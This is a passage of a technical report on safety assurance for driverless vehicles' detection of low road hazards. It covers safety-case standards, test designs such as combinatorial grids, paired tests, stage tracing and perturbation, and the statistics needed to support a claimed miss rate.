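| Scoping | Derive the component's safety requirements from the vehicle's | Detect a sign in 95% of frames within 80 m, with false detections in under 1% of frames and position errors of at most 1.2 m |
| Requirements | Turn these into measures of performance and robustness | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare |
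| Data | Show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Remove German signs not used in Britain, and add synthetic images of heavy rain |
| Learning | Record and justify the choice of model and training | Choose the version with the best trade-off between misses and false detections |
| Verification | Test on data kept separate from development, with extra difficult cases | Find the level of fog at which precision falls below 0.90 |
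| Deployment | Test the model on the vehicle's hardware and monitor it in use | Repeat the tests after compressing the model for the onboard computer |

This sequence is sound for low hazards too, but the example's numbers would not transfer well. A detector could meet the 95% requirement and still miss one object in 20 in every frame where that object appears. Mean average precision, which combines misses, false detections and location errors in one score, would hide the same problem. At ten frames a second, a 1% false-detection rate allows one false detection every ten seconds, so the tracker would have to remove nearly all of them to prevent repeated braking.

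In the data stage of the example, the developers have too few images of some wildlife warning signs, so they merge those signs into a single class. Merging all low objects into a "debris" class could hide that a detector finds pale boxes but not dark tyres. Difficult cases are also more common in the verification data than on the road, so the overall miss rate on those data does not estimate the miss rate in service. To estimate that, the developers would have to weight the miss rate in each stratum by how often the taxi encounters it.

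AMLAS covers only the learned component, and Paterson and colleagues recommend combining it with guidance on the whole system. For the taxi, the safety argument for the whole system has to include the ground filter and the rules for judging whether an object is safe to drive over. Paterson and colleagues also describe the choice of precise metrics for safety requirements as an open question.

### New roads and new software

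Even thorough tests cover only one version of the software in one set of places. Burton and colleagues warn that test data are likely to share the training data's biases, so a detector may do equally well on both and then fail elsewhere. Retraining the network for an update can also create a new blind spot even when it improves average performance, as ReCogDrive's weakening response to stationary cars suggests.

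The manufacturer can answer part of this by repeating the low-hazard tests for every release and comparing the results by stratum. It also needs to monitor the taxis in service. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, calls for safety performance indicators, measurements chosen to show when a claim in the safety case may be false. Wagner and Carlan distinguish lagging indicators, such as crashes, from leading ones, such as the rate of perception failures. They recommend acting when an indicator breaches its limit, which could include grounding the fleet while engineers find the cause.

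Missed objects are difficult to monitor in this way. The European Commission tested two possible indicators, distance to the vehicle ahead and time to collision, on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that they distinguished crashes from normal driving with AUCs of 0.883 and 0.832, respectively. But software cannot calculate either indicator for a brick it has not detected. If a taxi missed every brick, these indicators would give no warning until it hit something hard enough for the impact to register.

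Other signals can reveal some missed hazards. If the taxi first reports a crate at 8 m, engineers can check earlier recordings to see whether the crate was in view at 40 m. They can also check the recordings after an unexplained jolt at a wheel. A brick that passes unreported between the wheels leaves neither clue, so people or separate software would also have to search a random sample of recordings. This is expensive, but without it the manufacturer has little evidence that a low miss rate on the test track holds on the road.

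### The misses that remain

The last premise is weakest when the safeguards can fail for the same reason, such as when they rely on the same ground model. If the manufacturer uses a second detector, it can claim only the reduction in misses that it measures by testing both detectors on the same hazards.

Limiting the consequences of a miss is often more convincing. If the taxi slows to 30 km/h on dark, wet streets, its stopping distance falls from 39 m to about 16 m. A log first reported at 20 m would count as a miss at the higher speed, but the slower taxi can stop for it. The manufacturer could also remove the worst conditions from the operational design domain, provided the taxi can recognise them and stop operating.

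Whether a missed hazard is tolerable depends on who is harmed. A rare burst tyre at city speed may be acceptable, but running over a person is not, so the safety case should also cover what the taxi does after an impact. A case that covered only the failure to avoid the pedestrian would omit the Cruise robotaxi's second error, which was dragging her after hitting her.

If a manufacturer relies on drivers to catch the hazards that its driver-assistance system misses, it needs evidence of how often they do. The two men in the Tesla that hit a metal ramp, for example, did not react in time.

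### What the standards and laws require

UL 4600 lists many points for developers to consider when they build a safety case. It also covers independent assessment and requires developers to analyse how system changes affect the case, but it does not set a maximum miss rate for low objects. ISO 21448 requires developers to set criteria for acceptable risk, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour, but Wagner and Carlan note that the level depends on how much risk the organisation is willing to accept. Two manufacturers could therefore both follow ISO 21448 and accept very different numbers of collisions with debris.

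ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Paterson and colleagues describe it as addressing the verification and validation of learned components, and its guidance draws on AMLAS. For the taxi's perception network, it complements the other two standards, which cover the whole vehicle.

UN rules adopted in June 2026 will soon make safety cases a legal requirement in some countries. Under UN Regulation No. 185, authorities approve vehicles before sale, while Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries to write into their own law. Manufacturers must submit claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, which describes the January draft. The rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring in service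 than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a meeting report published by GlobalAutoRegs.

Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it takes effect unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party that drafted the rules, expected it to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Britain pointed out in September that some of the regulation's requirements have no matching instructions for assessing them, and the working party was still reviewing a guidance document that month, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

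The European Union already has approval rules for fully automated vehicles. They set performance requirements and tests, and they also require the manufacturer to demonstrate in documentation that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks, which is close to a safety case in substance.

The United States takes part in the agreement behind the global technical regulation, but Sidley considers it almost certain that the country will not copy the UN text into its own rules. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance. It is considering, among other topics, a chapter on safety cases, and is accepting comments until 31 July 2027.

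Published safety cases give little guidance on low hazards. Salay and colleagues found that the framework from Aurora, a self-driving vehicle developer, is high-level and contains no claims about individual components. Wagner and Carlan's framework is a template that each developer must fill in. The more detailed examples concern stop signs, stopped cars, and pedestrians in the path of a vehicle with emergency braking. None sets a miss rate for lost cargo or a distance at which a vehicle must detect it.

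## How to test for the blind spots

Tests for missed low hazards are more informative when they start from the known causes of misses. Each test changes something that one cause depends on, so the result shows whether that cause is at work. If a manufacturer just put some bricks on a track and counted the misses, it would learn how often its vehicles missed them but not why, and the test might never include the conditions where the software fails.

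| Weakness | Test | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The detector labels the object as road | Recolour the object to match the road | Proposal, though researchers already use paired scenes for other purposes |
| The software judges by appearance without checking height | Lay a flat picture of the object on the road | Proposal |
| The ground filter or a later step deletes the object | Record which stages still contain it | Ordinary debugging practice, proposed here as safety evidence |
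| The object stands out too little from the estimated road | Add small errors in pitch, speed or calibration, or vary the ground threshold | Fault injection is an established technique, but this use is a proposal |
| Several conditions have to coincide | Combine the conditions systematically | Established in software testing |

The proposals follow from how the software works, but they still need trials to show how many misses they reveal.

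### A grid of 720 conditions

A test team could combine five factors to test the driverless city taxi from the previous section. The levels below are illustrative, and several are close to a limit where part of the software is likely to fail.

| Factor | Levels | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 6, 10, 18 and 25 cm | Includes a flat brick, an object just under Autoware's 20 cm ground threshold, and a person lying down |
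| Contrast with the road | None, slight, moderate, strong | Networks are most likely to fail where the object resembles asphalt |
| Distance | 15, 23, 39, 53 and 80 m | The taxi needs 23 m to stop on a dry road and 39 m on a wet one |
| Lighting | Overcast day, low sun, night with headlights | Glare and darkness affect the image differently |
| Road profile | Level, crest, dip | A wrong ground model can hide an object or create a false one |

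This gives 4 × 4 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 720 cells. A common way to shorten such a list is pairwise coverage, in which every level of each factor occurs in at least one test with every level of every other factor. The grid contains 143 such pairs, and a single test covers ten of them. Height and distance form 20 pairs, and each test can cover only one of these, so the team needs at least 20 tests. A well-chosen set of 20 covers all 143 pairs.

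Pairwise coverage can easily fail to reveal a miss that needs three conditions at once, such as a dark tyre at night just beyond a crest. Contrast, lighting and road profile have 36 three-way combinations, and 20 tests can include at most 20 of them. Across all the factors, the grid has 533 three-way combinations. Twenty tests can cover at most 200 of these, and covering all 533 would take at least 80 tests.

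Pairwise testing also works best for software bugs that appear every time their conditions occur. If the taxi misses an object in a third of approaches, a single test has a two-in-three chance of showing nothing wrong. The team therefore has to repeat tests, and how many times depends on the miss rate it wants to demonstrate.

A car that starts 80 m away passes through all five distances in one approach, so the team can cover the full grid of 720 cells with 144 approaches, or 24 hours of testing at ten minutes each. It could run the full grid before a major release and use a pairwise set as a quick check after smaller changes. Results from the same approach are not independent, however, because the tracker retains earlier detections. To test a chain that comes into view only after a turn, the team has to reveal it at a chosen distance.

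Combinatorial testing, which includes pairwise coverage, is already used for vehicles. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of software testing in robotics, lists a study that compares combinatorial testing with automated search for testing driving systems.

Railway researchers have proposed a similar grid of sizes and distances. *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (2025) represents every obstacle as a plain cube and places it at different points along the track. It argues that learned classification of obstacles is not ready for licensing, so simple driving decisions should depend on whether something is there, regardless of what it is. This approach suits low hazards well, but the cubes range from 50 cm to 3 m, and a taxi needs test objects about 5 cm high. A network may also respond differently to a plain block than to a log, so the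 team should repeat some tests with real objects.

The 720-cell grid leaves out factors that could matter, such as orientation. A plank lying end-on presents a much smaller target than one lying across the lane. Shih and colleagues placed each object at four orientations in their laboratory tests. Adding four orientations would bring the grid to 2,880 cells, although a pairwise set would hardly grow. The standards organisation ASTM also lists surface properties in its practice for describing obstacles, including colour, reflectivity, opacity, porosity and uniformity.

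### Pairs that differ in one respect

The grid shows where misses occur, but its cells often differ in several properties. In a paired test, the team changes only one property. Cercola and colleagues did this when they gave a driving model simulated scenes that were identical except for an obstacle.

To test whether a detector relies on colour, the team can put the same crate in the same place twice, once in a contrasting colour and once painted to match the road. If the taxi first detects the contrasting crate at 60 m and the matching one at 20 m, colour accounts for most of the difference. If it detects both at 60 m, the detector is probably relying on the crate's shape or height.

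Suppose the team tests 40 pairs. The taxi detects both crates in 25 pairs, neither in two, only the contrasting crate in 12, and only the matching crate in one. The test for a colour effect uses only the 13 pairs in which the taxi detects one crate but not the other. If colour made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 1 would occur about 0.3% of the time, so the team could be fairly confident that colour matters.

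Paint can also change what the lidar measures. Automotive lidars use infrared light, and two paints that look the same in a camera image may reflect different amounts of it. The team therefore has to measure reflectivity at the laser's wavelength and keep it constant, or vary it separately. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes something close to a paired test for reflectivity. Its dummies are simple shapes representing standing and squatting people, covered in either molleton, a cloth that reflects little light, or denim, which reflects more.

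A second paired test replaces the object with a life-size picture printed on a thin sheet. The designer stretches the picture so it looks upright from the approaching camera, though this works well only around one distance. The sheet is harmless to drive over, so the taxi should not stop for it. Together with the recoloured crate, this test helps show what evidence the software requires.

| Crate that matches the road | Flat picture of a crate | Likely explanation |
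|---|---|---|
| Detected | Ignored | The software relies on geometry |
| Detected | Causes a stop | Either geometry or appearance is enough |
| Missed | Causes a stop | The software relies on appearance |
| Missed | Ignored | The software requires both |

These explanations assume that the taxi detects an ordinary crate at the same spot and does not stop on the empty road. Without those checks, a taxi that detected nothing would appear to require both kinds of evidence. The last three rows correspond to the choices in Ramos and colleagues' experiment, which were to accept a report from either detector, use the appearance network alone, or require both to agree.

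Stopping for the picture isn't always a fault. If the sheet shows a child, a manufacturer might reasonably prefer a false stop to the risk of ignoring a real child. The test is still useful because it shows that the taxi would probably also brake for a realistic advertisement on the road.

A shadow can serve as another harmless comparison. In one of Shih and colleagues' tests, a box stood beside the laser stripe without touching it, and the system correctly ignored the box's shadow. For a camera, the test team could place a crate outside the lane so that its shadow falls on the road, then check whether the detector treats the dark patch as an obstacle.

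### Tracing an object through the software

When a taxi drives over a plank, an observer at the trackside can't tell which part of the software missed or discarded it. Stage tracing identifies that part by recording, for every frame, whether each stage's output still contains the object.

The team first surveys the plank's position. It then checks the lidar points, the filtered points, the network's detections, the tracked objects and the planner's obstacle list at that position. It should also record the same stretch of road without the plank, because a box drawn around a low object includes some points from the road, and the empty recording shows how many.

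The table gives an illustrative trace for a plank 12 cm high and 60 cm wide, using a lidar with measurements 0.1° apart and Autoware's default thresholds. The network's scores are invented.

| Stage | 53 m away | 39 m away | 23 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar points on the plank | 8 | 15 | 45 |
| Points left after the ground filter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Network's score | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Network reports it (score of at least 0.35) | No | Yes | Yes |
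| Detection survives the validator | No | No | No |

The taxi does not brake at any of the three distances. At 53 m, both routes miss the plank. At 39 m and 23 m, the network detects it, but the validator deletes the detection because the ground filter has left no points to support it. Retraining the network would not help at those distances. The team can confirm the cause by rerunning the recording with the validator switched off and checking whether the plank's detection reaches the planner.

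Tracing can also show when a machine behaves correctly for the wrong reason. The robotic mower turned away from a hedgehog in only one of two runs, and a trace of that run would have shown whether the detection was at the hedgehog's position.

Some published procedures already separate detection from braking. The University of Lincoln's *Safety Stopping and Collision Avoidance Test Procedure v1.2* (2025) requires a farm robot to pass an offline detection and tracking test and a live detection test before it attempts the stopping test. The detection tests include a stationary obstacle, such as a trolley, and a person who may be partly hidden. If the robot fails to stop for something it had detected reliably, the fault is more likely to be in planning or braking than in detection. But these tests don't show which part of perception lost an object, and a trolley is much easier to detect than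 a plank.

By contrast, COVR's *Test Mobile Platform to Maintain a Separation Distance*, another protocol for farm machines, checks that the machine stops and measures its remaining distance from a fixed object or stationary person. This is the outcome that matters for safety, but if the machine stops too close, testers can't tell from the distance alone whether it detected the obstacle late or braked late.

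End-to-end driving models have fewer stages to record, so researchers can instead train a classifier to look for the obstacle in the model's internal data, as Cercola and colleagues did, or hide part of the image and see what changes inside the network. Burton and colleagues used the second method on their pedestrian detector, comparing each feature's average activity over a person's lower half with its average over the whole image, before and after masking that half. For a crate, testers could mask the shadow underneath. If the relevant features then became inactive, the detector would probably struggle on overcast days.

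### Adding small errors until the object disappears

The taxi may detect an object in a test but come close to missing it. A perturbation test measures how close it came. The team takes a recording in which the software detects the object, adds a small error to the recording, and runs the software again, increasing the error until the software no longer detects the object.

If a ground filter with a 5 cm threshold estimates the road more than 5 cm too high at the position of a 10 cm object, it counts even the top of the object as ground. The table shows the pitch error that would cause this. The last column assumes that pitch errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05° and that everything else is measured perfectly.

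| Distance | Pitch error that hides the object | Chance of an error that large |
|---|---|---|
| 23 m | 0.12° | 0.6% |
| 39 m | 0.07° | 7% |
| 53 m | 0.05° | 14% |

On a smooth track, the system might detect the hazard at all three distances, but the margins at 39 m and 53 m are so small that ordinary bumps would sometimes cause a miss. Any system fails if the added error is large enough, so the team should measure how much pitch, speed and calibration vary in service and test errors across that range.

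When a car pitches, the image and the motion sensor readings both change, and the software may correct for the pitch. To simulate a pitch error that the software has failed to correct, the team should alter only the reported pitch, not the image. Altering the image as well would test whether the software makes the correction.

Speed errors affect software that uses the measured speed to align successive camera frames. With a camera 1.5 m above the road, the top of a 10 cm object moves through the image as a point on the road would if the car had travelled about 7% farther. If the software overestimates the speed by 7%, the top of the object moves exactly as the software expects the road to move. For a 6 cm brick, the same happens with an overestimate of about 4%. Software that fits the alignment to the visible road instead should be almost unaffected, so this test also shows which method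 a system uses.

To test calibration errors, the team should apply the same error to every frame of an approach, since a wrongly mounted camera affects them all. It can also raise the ground threshold from 5 to 25 cm in small steps, noting when each object disappears and how many false obstacles remain on the empty road. An object that disappears at 21 cm when the normal setting is 20 cm has very little margin.

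Burton and colleagues raise two doubts that also apply here, about a related technique that tries to prove that small changes to a chosen image cannot alter a network's answer. The result depends heavily on which images the researchers choose, and its connection to overall performance is unclear. The team should therefore start from recordings across the whole grid, because perturbing only recordings of pale crates in daylight will reveal little about dark tyres at night. A large margin may help explain a miss rate, but the team cannot use it as a measure of that rate.

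Burton and colleagues also warn that the lenses, image filters and buffers in the vehicle may differ from those used in training. A simple way to check whether these differences matter is to run each recording through the vehicle's own image processing and compressed network.

### Tracks, inserted objects, simulation and search

Tests can use real objects or artificial ones, and the choice affects which causes of misses they can expose.

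| Method | Main strength | Main weakness for low hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Physical object on a track | Real sensors, light and suspension movement | Few places, objects and weather conditions |
| Object inserted into real recordings | Wide variety of real roads | Shadows, image movement and lidar points may be wrong |
| Simulation | Control over every condition | The road and sensors may be unrealistically clean |
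| Automated failure search | Finds failures in fewer tests | Does not measure how often they occur |

Track tests give the most convincing evidence for a single object, but they are slow and hard to vary. Choe, Wu and colleagues (*HazardNet*, 2023) placed 30 kinds of debris on private roads and recorded each approach from about 200 m away. They noted that real debris is extremely difficult to find, even with data from millions of customers' cars, and that staging it on motorways is not possible. Physical testing is therefore hardest in the conditions where fast cars most need to detect debris.

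Inserting objects into real images solves part of this problem. Choe and colleagues created varied images of 20 object models, such as tyres, logs and mattresses, and matched their lighting and weather to recorded street scenes. They placed the objects on the road in the car's path or beside it, and rejected impossible positions, such as a rock above a truck. But they did not account for the objects' shadows or the direction of the light. A detector that relies on the shadow beneath a tyre could miss an inserted tyre but detect a real one. A detector trained on these images could also learn to recognise objects without shadows.

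Testing motion or lidar software this way is harder. At 20 m, the top of a 10 cm object shifts by about half a pixel relative to the road after 1 m of travel, so an insertion error of half a pixel could double or cancel the signal. For lidar, the team has to add points on the object and remove the road points that the object would block. If those road points are left in, the ground filter receives points from a flat road passing through the object.

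Simulation can produce consistent images and lidar points from any position, but its roads are often smoother than real ones, which makes ground filtering too easy. The filter that deleted the top of a 10 cm object 16% of the time when height errors were 5 cm would almost never do so in a simulator with errors of 1 cm. Before trusting a simulated test, the team should compare the scatter of height measurements on empty simulated and real roads.

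Automated failure search uses the results of earlier tests to choose each new one. For the taxi on a wet road, the search could score each approach by subtracting the 39 m limit from the distance at which the software first reports the object, so a first report at 45 m scores 6 m. The search then slightly changes the object's colour, the lighting or the road's slope, keeps changes that lower the score, and continues until the score falls below zero. It should restart from several sets of conditions, since it could otherwise keep finding the same failure.

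When only one factor varies, the team can halve the search range after each test. Finding the lowest detectable height between 6 and 25 cm, to the nearest centimetre, then takes about five tests instead of 20. This works only if taller objects are always easier to detect, which may not hold when a lidar beam happens to hit a low object and pass over a slightly taller one farther away.

The search deliberately targets unusual cases, so the team can't use the frequency of the failures it finds as a miss rate. Some failures may result from flaws in the simulator. The team should recreate the important failures with physical objects, and keep some objects and roads out of any retraining. Paterson and colleagues recommend analysing the conditions that cause failures and using them to revise the robustness requirements and collect more data.

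### How far synthetic results carry over

Choe and colleagues trained the same network in three ways and tested each version on inserted and real objects. The table shows mean average precision, which combines missed objects, false detections and location errors.

| Training images | Test on inserted objects | Test on real objects |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted objects only | 97.8% | 35.4% |
| Real objects only | 4.2% | 76.4% |
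| Both | 97.1% | 80.5% |

Inserted objects helped training when the researchers combined them with real ones. But a developer who tested only on inserted objects would have chosen the version that performed worst on real debris and rejected one that performed more than twice as well.

The real test was also somewhat biased, because the team staged its debris at a limited number of sites. The team attributes the 4.2% score to the network having adapted too closely to those sites. The real training and test images probably showed many of the same sites and objects, so the 76.4% may overstate how well that version would do elsewhere.

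The network trained only on inserted objects did worst on the real objects that appeared tallest in the image, which should have been the easiest. It scored 6.2% on objects over 100 pixels tall, compared with 35.1% on those 8 to 25 pixels tall. Choe and colleagues attribute this to having few inserted objects close to the car. A gap in the synthetic data can therefore create a blind spot at close range, where a human would easily see the object.

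Newer results are more encouraging but uneven. LARAD, the 2026 method trained on street images with objects moved into the road, did very well on one benchmark of real anomalies but less well on Lost and Found. Theodoridis and colleagues checked that an ordinary detector could find the people and cars they had inserted. This is a sensible way to confirm that the objects are recognisable, but a driving model might still react differently to a real car than to an inserted one. Neither study directly compares the same low objects in real and synthetic form.

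A manufacturer could make that comparison by recreating a sample of its track tests synthetically. Suppose it does so for 100 conditions, and the taxi misses the real object in 20 of them. The synthetic test reproduces eight of those misses and adds two that did not occur on the track. The two methods agree in 86% of conditions, even though the synthetic test does not reproduce 12 of the 20 real misses. The manufacturer should therefore report agreement on misses separately from overall agreement.

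### What official tests put in the vehicle's path

The standard objects used in official tests of driverless industrial trucks mainly represent people. *Automated Guided Vehicle Bumper Test Method Development* (Norcross, Bostelman and Falco, 2015) gives the dimensions shared by the older European standard EN 1525 and the US standard B56.5. One test piece is a cylinder 20 cm in diameter and 60 cm long, lying in the vehicle's path. The other is 7 cm in diameter and stands 40 cm tall. According to *Sicherheitsbezogenes Sensorsystem für fahrerlose Transportfahrzeuge* (Korte, 2020), the first represents a person lying down and the second represents the lower leg of someone standing.

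The international standard ISO 3691-4 replaced EN 1525. Korte, who worked from a 2018 draft, found no difference between the two standards' requirements for detecting people, so the test cylinders should have the same dimensions in both. A truck with a laser plane 15 cm above the floor can detect both cylinders and still run into a 10 cm plank. By contrast, the hedgehog dummies proposed for testing mowers include one only 7 cm high.

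ISO 3691-4 does make the test more demanding in another way, because the assessment has to include the brakes. EN 1525 required the detection system to produce a signal that allowed the truck to stop, whereas the 2020 edition of ISO 3691-4 requires the truck to stop before its rigid parts touch a stationary person, according to TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021).

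According to Korte, the US standard adds specified approach speeds, an angled position for the lying cylinder and a further test piece for general obstacles. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Grid-Video Obstacle Measurement* (2017) says the 2012 edition describes a test of whether the vehicle detects the pieces beyond its minimum stopping distance, at half and full rated speed. This is close to the definition of a miss used here, which includes detections that come too late.

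Testing learned perception also requires test pieces in more than one colour. In ASTM's practice for describing obstacles, the US cylinders are flat black. Black surfaces often reflect little of a laser scanner's light, so these cylinders are a demanding test for that sensor. For a camera, the difficulty depends on the floor, because a black cylinder is easy to see on pale concrete but may be hard to see on dark asphalt.

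A revision of ISO 3691-4 was open for public comment until 9 September 2026 (DIN, the German standards body, *ISO/DIS 3691-4*, 2026). Its contents list includes test layouts for trucks that drive straight, follow a curve or swing sideways, and diagrams of areas that the forks or other parts of the truck block from the sensors' view. The list places foreseeable objects in the truck's path under site preparation, which suggests that the operator is expected to deal with at least some of them.

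ASTM's (2022) guide to testing driverless industrial vehicles adds a pallet, a cable cover, forklift tines, a ladder and a chair to the three US test pieces. ASTM chose objects with features that had caused problems for such vehicles, and several are low enough to fit beneath a safety scanner's laser plane. A warehouse operator testing for low hazards would learn more from the cable cover and the tines than from the cylinders.

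These industrial standards don't automatically extend to public places. ISO 3691-4:2023 excludes trucks intended for public zones and hazards that arise on public roads (ISO, 2023). *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* used ISO 13482 and ISO/TS 15066 as its core safety standards for a robot in a park. Its main test pieces include dummies of people, a hiking pole 2 cm thick and a chrome leg from a charcoal grill, 1.1 cm thick. Thin and shiny objects test a depth camera well, but the squatting dummy is 50 cm tall, and the main set has no dummy lying down.

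For cars, the UN's lane-keeping range test uses a road user as the target, and the draft of the 2026 rules for driverless vehicles set no minimum object size. A manufacturer could therefore satisfy both without showing that its vehicle detects a brick, unless the authority asks for that evidence.

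## How many trials support a claimed miss rate

Even a test with the right objects covers only a sample of the encounters a vehicle will have on the road. A driverless taxi that detects every hazard in a short test may still miss one in fifty in service, so the manufacturer has to work out how high the miss rate could be even when the test records no misses.

### The rule of three

Suppose the taxi misses each hazard with the same probability p, and a miss in one encounter doesn't make a miss in another more likely. It then gets through n encounters without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that brings this probability down to 5%:

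(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, n encounters without a miss support a claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 3/n. The 3 approximates −ln 0.05. A claim of at most 1% therefore needs about 300 encounters without a miss, and a claim of at most 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000. The 95% confidence means that if the true miss rate were above 1%, fewer than 5% of 300-encounter tests would have no misses.

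Kalra and Paddock write in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that level, 69 encounters without a miss would support the 1% claim, so a claimed miss rate is hard to interpret without its confidence level.

The illustrative limits for the four strata in the taxi's safety case range from 0.2% to 1%. Supporting all four takes about 3,000 clean encounters, half of them with logs, tyres and crates by day. At ten minutes per approach, that is 500 hours of testing.

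A taxi that only just meets the 1% limit will usually fail a test that requires 300 encounters without a miss. With a true miss rate of 0.5%, it has a 22% chance of passing, and even at 0.1% the chance is only 74%. The manufacturer can instead plan a longer test that allows one or two misses. At most one miss in 473 encounters, or two in 628, also supports the 1% limit, provided the manufacturer fixes the number of encounters in advance.

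### Repeated approaches to the same objects

These figures are too optimistic if the encounters are not independent. Three hundred frames without a miss from one approach to a log count as one encounter, which supports only an upper limit of 95% on the miss rate.

Repeated approaches to one object add more information than extra frames, but less than approaches to new objects. As the repeated failure at one fallen tree suggests, a car that misses an object once may well miss it again. Suppose a team approaches each object m times, and any two results for the same object have a correlation of ρ. If v is the variance of a single result, the number of misses for one object has variance

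m·v + m(m − 1)·ρ·v = m·v·[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Independent results would give m·v, so the correlation multiplies the variance by the factor in square brackets. Dividing the number of encounters by that factor gives the effective sample:

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With 300 encounters from 10 objects, m is 30. If ρ is 0.5, the factor is 15.5 and the effective sample is about 19. The table shows how the limit changes when the team spreads the same 300 clean encounters over more objects.

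| Objects | Approaches to each | Effective sample | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 19 | 14% |
| 30 | 10 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 100 | 3 | 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 1.0% |

Further approaches to the same ten objects would add almost nothing, because the effective sample could never exceed 20.

The correction is approximate because the exact limit depends on how the misses cluster. If the taxi misses some objects a little over half the time and never misses the others, the limit for ten objects is about 15%. If the objects' miss rates follow a beta distribution, a common model for such variation, the limit is about 7%. A test with no misses can't show which pattern applies or how large ρ is, but the team can estimate ρ from earlier tests in which the taxi did miss objects. Without such tests, the cautious choice is to count each object once, which gives a limit of 26% for ten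 objects.

Different objects can also produce correlated results if the team tests them on the same track on the same afternoon. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, note that a sudden change in driving conditions can make consecutive mistakes very likely. Their model uses the overall probability of failure and the probability that one failure follows another. Suppose the taxi misses 1% of hazards overall, but has a 95% chance of missing the next hazard after a miss, so that misses come in runs of about 20. It would then have an 85% chance of completing 300 encounters without a miss, compared with 5% if its misses were independent.

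In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) applied this reasoning to a nuclear plant's protection system and concluded that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". They also found that, in some scenarios, a test with no failures supports less confidence than one with a few. One reason may be that isolated failures are evidence against long runs, and a test with no failures cannot provide that evidence.

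### How an average hides a blind spot

Suppose 2% of the taxi's encounters with hazards involve dark objects on wet roads at night. If the taxi detects half of those objects and every other hazard, its overall detection rate is 0.98 × 100% + 0.02 × 50% = 99%.

A random test can easily fail to expose a blind spot in a rarer stratum. If the dark objects made up 0.5% of encounters, a random sample of 300 would contain one or two of them on average, and the taxi would have a 47% chance of completing the sample without a miss. Ten independent encounters from that stratum would have a 99.9% chance of producing at least one miss. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* also argues for targeted testing because random tests may use almost the whole test budget on uninformative safe cases.

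Real crash rates also vary between strata. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities from 2021 to 2024. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. The Austin sample was small, so the difference there may be due to chance, which can make a small stratum look either worse or better than it is.

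A manufacturer can't realistically set a separate miss-rate limit for each of the 144 kinds of approach in the factor grid. A 1% limit would require 300 encounters without a miss for each kind, which adds up to 7,200 hours of testing. The grid is more useful for finding conditions where perception performs poorly, after which the team can estimate miss rates for a few broad strata.

Even four strata need some extra testing. If each limit has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low can approach 20%. Using 98.75% confidence for each limit keeps that combined chance at or below 5%, but raises the total number of clean encounters from 3,000 to about 4,400.

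### What miles with few injuries show

Mileage evidence doesn't depend on engineers choosing the right test objects, because the cars encounter whatever is on the road. Waymo reports that its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Two single-vehicle crashes injured people, compared with 72 expected for human drivers. This category presumably includes most collisions with debris and chains.

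Waymo's record is strong evidence about injuries. The taxi's safety case aimed for at most one harmful collision with a low stationary hazard per 10 million km. Waymo's total distance is about 437 million km, and with two events the 95% upper limit on the rate is 6.3 divided by the distance, or one per 69 million km. Even if both crashes involved low hazards, the upper limit for collisions that injure someone would be about one-seventh of the target rate, assuming Waymo classed no other such collisions under a different crash type.

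The same record is weak evidence of how often Waymo's cars miss hazards. At the earlier assumption of 100 hazards per million km, they would have encountered about 43,700. If one miss in 1,000 injured someone, a miss rate of 14% would still be compatible with two injury crashes. The 16 chain and gate collisions behind Waymo's 2025 recall injured nobody, so this known weakness does not appear in the injury figures.

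Crash reports may also have become less useful for finding missed low objects. Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to log even minor incidents as crashes. IIHS gives the example of a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park. The new reporting threshold makes comparisons with human drivers easier, but it may exclude some incidents in which a vehicle hits a brick it failed to detect.

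Waymo's comparison covers city streets, not freeways. It pools data from many software versions, so it shows the effect of the service as a whole, not the miss rate of the current release. Waymo's safety case addresses whether a release is safe enough.

Fatality rates are even harder to assess. Kalra and Paddock calculated that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they match the US human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They estimated that 100 cars driving day and night would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo has since driven almost 275 million miles, but considers this too few to draw a separate conclusion about fatalities.

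Many miles of testing can also leave most causes of failure undiscovered. Koopman (2018), a specialist in self-driving car safety, compared two cases in which a car encounters an unsafe surprise once every million miles. In the first case, there are 100 kinds of surprise, and a billion miles of testing reveals each about ten times, so engineers have a chance to fix them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, and the same testing reveals only 1% of them. Fixing those increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million to only 1.01 million miles.

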